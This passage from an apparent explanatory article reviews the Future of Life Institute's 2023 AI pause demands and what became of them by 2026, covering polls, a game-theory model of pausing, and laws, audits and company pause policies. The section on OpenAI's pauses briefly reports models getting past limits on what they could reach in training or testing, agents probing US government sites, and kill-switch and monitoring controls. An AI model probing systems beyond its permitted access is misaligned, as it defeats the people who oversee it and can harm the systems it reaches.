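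Tegmark counted on politicians listening to voters, but voters had not made AI a priority. According to AI Impacts' review, fewer than 1% of Americans named it as the most important problem facing the country, and AIPI conceded that it mattered less to voters than other issues. Politicians could therefore ignore voters' preferences on AI with little political risk.

Later surveys show that the preference lasted. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast and 2.5% too slowly. YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought it was too fast and 2% too slow earlier in May 2026, and 65% and 1% at the end of that month. The questions were not identical, but in both years hardly anyone thought AI was developing too slowly.

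### What the expert surveys measured

In the companion paper, FLI also cited two surveys of researchers. It wrote that half of AI experts saw a 10% chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. That figure is the median answer to one question in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which about one in six of those invited took part. AI Impacts asked a different random group of respondents a broader question, about extinction or loss of power from AI by any route. Their median answer was 5%, which FLI did not mention. The broader danger cannot be less likely than the narrower one, so the gap probably reflects chance and wording.

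The second survey supports a weaker claim than the one FLI made. FLI wrote that 36% of "AI researchers" believed AI could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe", and credited a Stanford report. The report took the number from a 2022 survey of specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, in which 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI could cause such a catastrophe this century. Both surveys show that a large share of experts took the possibility of disaster seriously, but not that they expected it.

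### Can one company pause alone?

In arguing for regulation, FLI assumes that competition keeps companies from pausing on their own. Game theory can make this assumption precise. Suppose two leading companies, A and B, must each either pause or keep training. If both pause, they hold their positions and gain time to work on safety, which is worth 3 to each. If both train, each bears the cost and danger of a race and gets 1. If only one trains, it takes the market and gets 4, while the other gets 0. The table gives A's payoff first.

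| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A trains | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by training instead of 3 by pausing. If B trains, A gets 1 by training instead of 0, so A does better by training in either case. The same holds for B, so both train and get 1, although both would have preferred to pause together and get 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is the simplest form of a race to the bottom, in which each company becomes less cautious because it expects its rivals to do the same.

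Unlike a promise, a law can change these numbers. Suppose a company that trains illegally has a probability *p* of being caught and fined *F*. Training is then worth *pF* less on average, and once *pF* is greater than 1, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. With a fine of 2, the authorities would have to catch more than half of violators. With a fine of 10, catching more than one in ten would be enough. Compute registration would raise *p* by making large training runs harder to hide.

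Verification helps even without a fine, since a company that discovers its rival cheating can start training again. Suppose payoffs build up evenly over six months and A cheats from the first day. A earns at a rate of 4 until B finds out after *m* months, then at a rate of 1 for the rest. If A were honest, it would earn at a rate of 3 throughout, so A gains by cheating from the start only if B needs more than four months to notice. Near the end of a fixed pause, however, a company that cheats risks little, because the six months will be over before its rival can respond. Permanent rules of the kind FLI wanted in September avoid this problem.

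FLI's hope in March for a joint public commitment would be realistic if each company feared a catastrophe enough to value training alone at, say, 2 instead of 4. Each company would then prefer to pause if it was confident its rival would too, and a credible promise could be enough. The events of 2023 do not show which numbers are closer to the truth. With either set of numbers, a company that expects its rival to train will also train.

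Real companies can also choose something between a full stop and a full race. A company with a lead can give up part of it. OpenAI, for example, waited more than six months before releasing GPT-4. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop under certain conditions, even if its rivals did not. So a company can pause alone, but doing so puts it at a disadvantage and is hard to sustain. People inside the industry have since asked for a joint solution. Democracy Now! reported in 2026 that more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies wanted the US government to back international tools to "deliberately pace" development.

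A pause could backfire if only the careful companies stop, because the careless ones would gain ground and might end up with the most powerful systems. Chips also improve while training is on hold, so companies could make a larger jump when it resumes. These dangers are greatest with a short, voluntary pause, and smaller if the rules cover every large developer and stay in force until a system meets the standard.

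### The objection about China

This worry is most commonly about countries. Albergotti asked Tegmark how a pause in the West would keep China or Russia from going ahead. Tegmark called the problem "overhyped" and said that technology lobbyists used it to derail regulation. He pointed out that China had cracked down on its technology companies harder than the United States had. In his view, the Chinese Communist Party was terrified that a company might overthrow it by building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. He said each government would first restrain its own companies out of self-interest, and then they would negotiate, as the United States and the Soviet Union had done to avoid nuclear war.

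His argument works better for private companies than for governments. A state that wants to stay in control has good reason to forbid a private superintelligence, but it may still want one of its own. China's crackdown is weak evidence either way, since its 2023 rules on generative AI exempt research that does not reach the public.

Tegmark answered that if anyone built a superintelligence that escaped control, everyone would die, whatever their nationality. In the example, a government that believes him would value winning the race at less than 3 and would prefer a joint pause. A government that expects to control its systems would still value winning at 4. The objection therefore depends more on whether both governments come to think that such systems are uncontrollable than on China in particular.

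In March, FLI argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That argument does not apply to permanent licensing, which could delay American models for much longer. FLI's leaders seem to have understood this, because in September they emphasized Chinese participation more. Aguirre told Axios that it was "absolutely critical" for China to play a leading role at the British summit.

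American voters were less troubled by the objection than the companies' lobbyists were. In the companion paper, FLI cited a poll question from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) that asked whether the country should limit how powerful AI models can become, even at the risk of American companies falling behind China; 67% agreed and 14% disagreed. The result probably comes from AIPI's second poll (2023), for which YouGov questioned 1,118 voters from 2 to 6 September. This is better evidence than most of FLI's polling because the question included a downside. That downside was commercial, however, and voters might have answered differently if asked about falling behind China's military.

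## What became of the demands by December 2026

By December 2026 the European Union and several American states had passed laws covering parts of FLI's programme, and the leading companies had promised some of the rest. Many other groups had asked for the same things, so a later rule's resemblance to one of FLI's demands is no evidence that FLI brought it about.

### Compute registration

The United States acted first, less than six weeks after the September statement. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the federal government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of computing clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster with that peak speed, running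 at 40% of it, would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. FLI published the same figure of 10²⁶ for its Level 3 on the day Biden signed the order. The figures may match only because 10²⁶ is a round number a few times above the number of operations used to train GPT-4.

Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

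The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is harder to undo. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The California and New York laws use a higher threshold and apply most of their duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What developers must report | Dates |
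|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10²⁶ | Training plans, security and test results; large clusters | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | That a model has reached the threshold or will reach it, within two weeks | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | 10²⁶ | Serious safety incidents; summaries of the risks from using models internally | From January 2026 |
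| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) ranks the Illinois, New York and California laws as the three strongest in the country.

Only the EU's rule amounts to registration of large models, and it doesn't cover the computing clusters that FLI also wanted governments to track. Since Biden's order ended, the rules in the table have relied on developers to count their own computing operations and report their own incidents. A regulator would have trouble detecting a training run that a developer did not report.

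### Independent audits

An early attempt to make audits compulsory failed in California. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener's next bill became the law in the table. It requires developers to publish how far they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to use any.

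Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them but may do so themselves. A code of practice from July 2025 also calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions. Companies can decline to sign the code, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit both the code and California's law.

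The American federal government has obtained promises from AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the voluntary commitments of July 2023, did not sign. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to several, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls are meant to stop models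 from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also arrive a month before the standards are due, and the companies will write those standards. FLI's April 2023 plan called for accredited auditors, common standards and a certificate that a developer had to earn. An auditor hired by the company may still find serious problems, but cannot keep a model off the market.

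Some company leaders have gone further in public. Brakel (2026) credits the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI with proposing on-site inspectors to test their systems. In *We must pressure AI companies*, FLI's reply to a joint call by several heads of state, he calls this an excellent first step and also asks for binding oversight.

### Licensing and liability

Neither the EU nor the United States has adopted the licensing system FLI described. In the EU, a company can release a model without permission, although the European Commission can later require the company to restrict or withdraw it.

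The American government nevertheless held up several releases in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. These cases show that the government could stop a release, at least for a while, under an existing law, although Aguirre had complained in 2023 that the brakes did not exist.

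An important difference between these restrictions and a licence is that a licence applicant knows what to prove. Nolan describes the restrictions as having few rules and little transparency. By August the administration was working on a regular review of models before release, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would have access to their models. The review was also voluntary, and it would apply when a company wanted to release a model, which is late if the danger arises during training.

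FLI's demand for liability has advanced furthest in Europe, though through consumer law. The European Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but a revised directive on defective products treats software as a product and covers AI systems that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective system will not have to prove that the developer was careless, which was the core of FLI's demand for strict liability. They must still show that the system was defective, but judges may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

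In *The Pause Letter*, a review marking the letter's anniversary, Aguirre (2024) still saw "little-to-no legal liability" for companies when people misuse their systems to do harm. By September 2026, FLI also feared that liability would be weakened, and Brakel warned governments against shielding AI companies from lawsuits in exchange for their cooperation on safety.

### International action

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and agreed to cooperate on safety. China signed, as did every other power that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had wanted to attend. To that extent, the result resembles the draft FLI had offered in September. But the governments did not commit to compulsory audits or to monitoring computing power, and they did not set up a working group to design a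 global agency. They did commission an international scientific report on AI risks, led by Yoshua Bengio.

FLI had proposed a summit every six months, with the second in May 2024. The second took place that month in Seoul, the third in Paris in February 2025, and the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026, so the gap between meetings grew from six months to nine and then to twelve. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration in Paris.

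The idea of an international authority came back at the United Nations in September 2026, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to world leaders.

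*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked the Council for safeguards. Amodei wanted common testing standards and a way to verify what models can do. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create a new global governance structure. Britain sided with the companies and plans to make control of AI central to the G20's discussions when it holds the presidency in 2027.

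The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI, as FLI had urged. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI's dangers and coordinate on safety. Trump soon added that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

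### What would make a company pause?

In December 2023, three months after FLI put this question to the companies, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework. The policy graded a model's dangers and committed the company to pausing development at the highest grade, "Critical". At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

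Anthropic gave the most detailed answer in 2023 but later withdrew it. When it dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". FLI uses the same reasoning about competition to argue for regulation. Four months later, Anthropic called for a worldwide agreement to slow or temporarily pause the development of new frontier models, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). This position is more realistic about competition than the 2023 policy, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything until the others agree.

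Employees across the industry took up the idea of a joint slowdown on 28 July 2026 in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, according to Notebookcheck. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan counted more than 1,200 signatories, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. They included Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement as companies.

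Amodei had not signed the pause letter, and the new statement was easier to sign because it did not ask anyone to stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it when the time came, rather than a pause itself. The employees had asked the government for help. Five weeks later, Bores and fellow legislators instead asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves immediately and let outsiders verify it, because the technology would probably move faster than governments.

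OpenAI halted some of its own work twice, after incidents in which its models got past the limits on what they could reach during training or testing. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, was at the Critical level for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI disclosed the first halt on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

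It is debatable whether OpenAI fully kept its promise, since some of Astra's training went on in places that met stricter security rules. Even so, the precautions took considerable computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models added about 20% to what was needed to run them.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month. In 2023, FLI had worried about this kind of change. OpenAI said that much of the old text dealt with dangers that had been theoretical, and it promised broader safeguards. The new rules may be stricter, but OpenAI was revising them on its own authority just as a model first came close to the top grade. A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced that its most capable models did not require a pause, given the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

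In the second, broader halt, OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It said publicly that it would resume only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards, and it decided for itself when it had met that condition.

The "how" part of FLI's question has a much better answer than it had in 2023. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sets out the company's procedure, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes in detail. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. A central system called Control Room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It runs on the model's servers, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If Control Room fails, output from frontier models also stops. In September,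 staff had needed two and a half hours to stop a job that the monitoring system had flagged within 15 minutes.

A model must also pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. FLI's licensing plan rested on a similar idea, but a public authority would have judged the evidence. At OpenAI, an internal group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee the decisions. OpenAI's kill-switch also belongs to the company, unlike the one FLI proposed for the authorities in October 2023.

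On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggest capping how far superintelligence may exceed people, and raising the cap as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They would measure progress by perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct tokens in a text of *N* tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

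perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity reflects better training methods, which a limit on training compute misses. But a regulator can apply a compute limit before training starts, and can measure perplexity only after a model is at least partly trained. Scores are also comparable only if every company tests on the same text and no model has seen it before. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

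### FLI's own position

FLI's position developed during these years. In his March 2024 review, Aguirre applauded Biden's order, the Bletchley Declaration and the AI Act, but found the most powerful systems "still largely ungoverned". He renewed the call for outside audits and liability without proposing a new date or length for a pause. He also criticised companies that would consider pausing only once their experiments had become plainly dangerous, an objection that applies to policies like Anthropic's. He doubted that society needed ever larger general systems, since narrower, more controllable ones might bring the same benefits.

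In October 2025 FLI went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories to this statement, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. A poll released with it found that about two in three American adults did not want anyone to create superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe and controllable.

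This was narrower than the pause letter because it exempted any system short of superintelligence, including many far more powerful than GPT-4, but stricter because the prohibition had no end date. Critics such as the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement did not explain how a moratorium would work. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a show of agreement can prompt people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of a short statement, but the two conditions especially need detail. FLI did not say how large a majority of scientists would count as a consensus, or who would decide whether the public had agreed.

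The demands of September 2026 were more concrete. During the week of the UN meetings, Aguirre asked every country to require licences both before AI systems are developed and before they are released, which closed the gap in the September 2023 statement. He also wanted executives to be criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and countries to bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from their markets, which even a country without AI companies of its own could do.

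He also asked for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of designing and training their successors. FLI was again calling for an immediate stop, but to a way of doing research instead of to models above a certain size. Such a stop may be harder to check from outside, because an inspector who finds a large cluster still has to learn what the models on it are doing. Brakel addressed part of this problem in his statement of 28 September, when he urged governments to invest in technology for verifying how hardware is used, so that the United States and China could one day sign an agreement that each could check.
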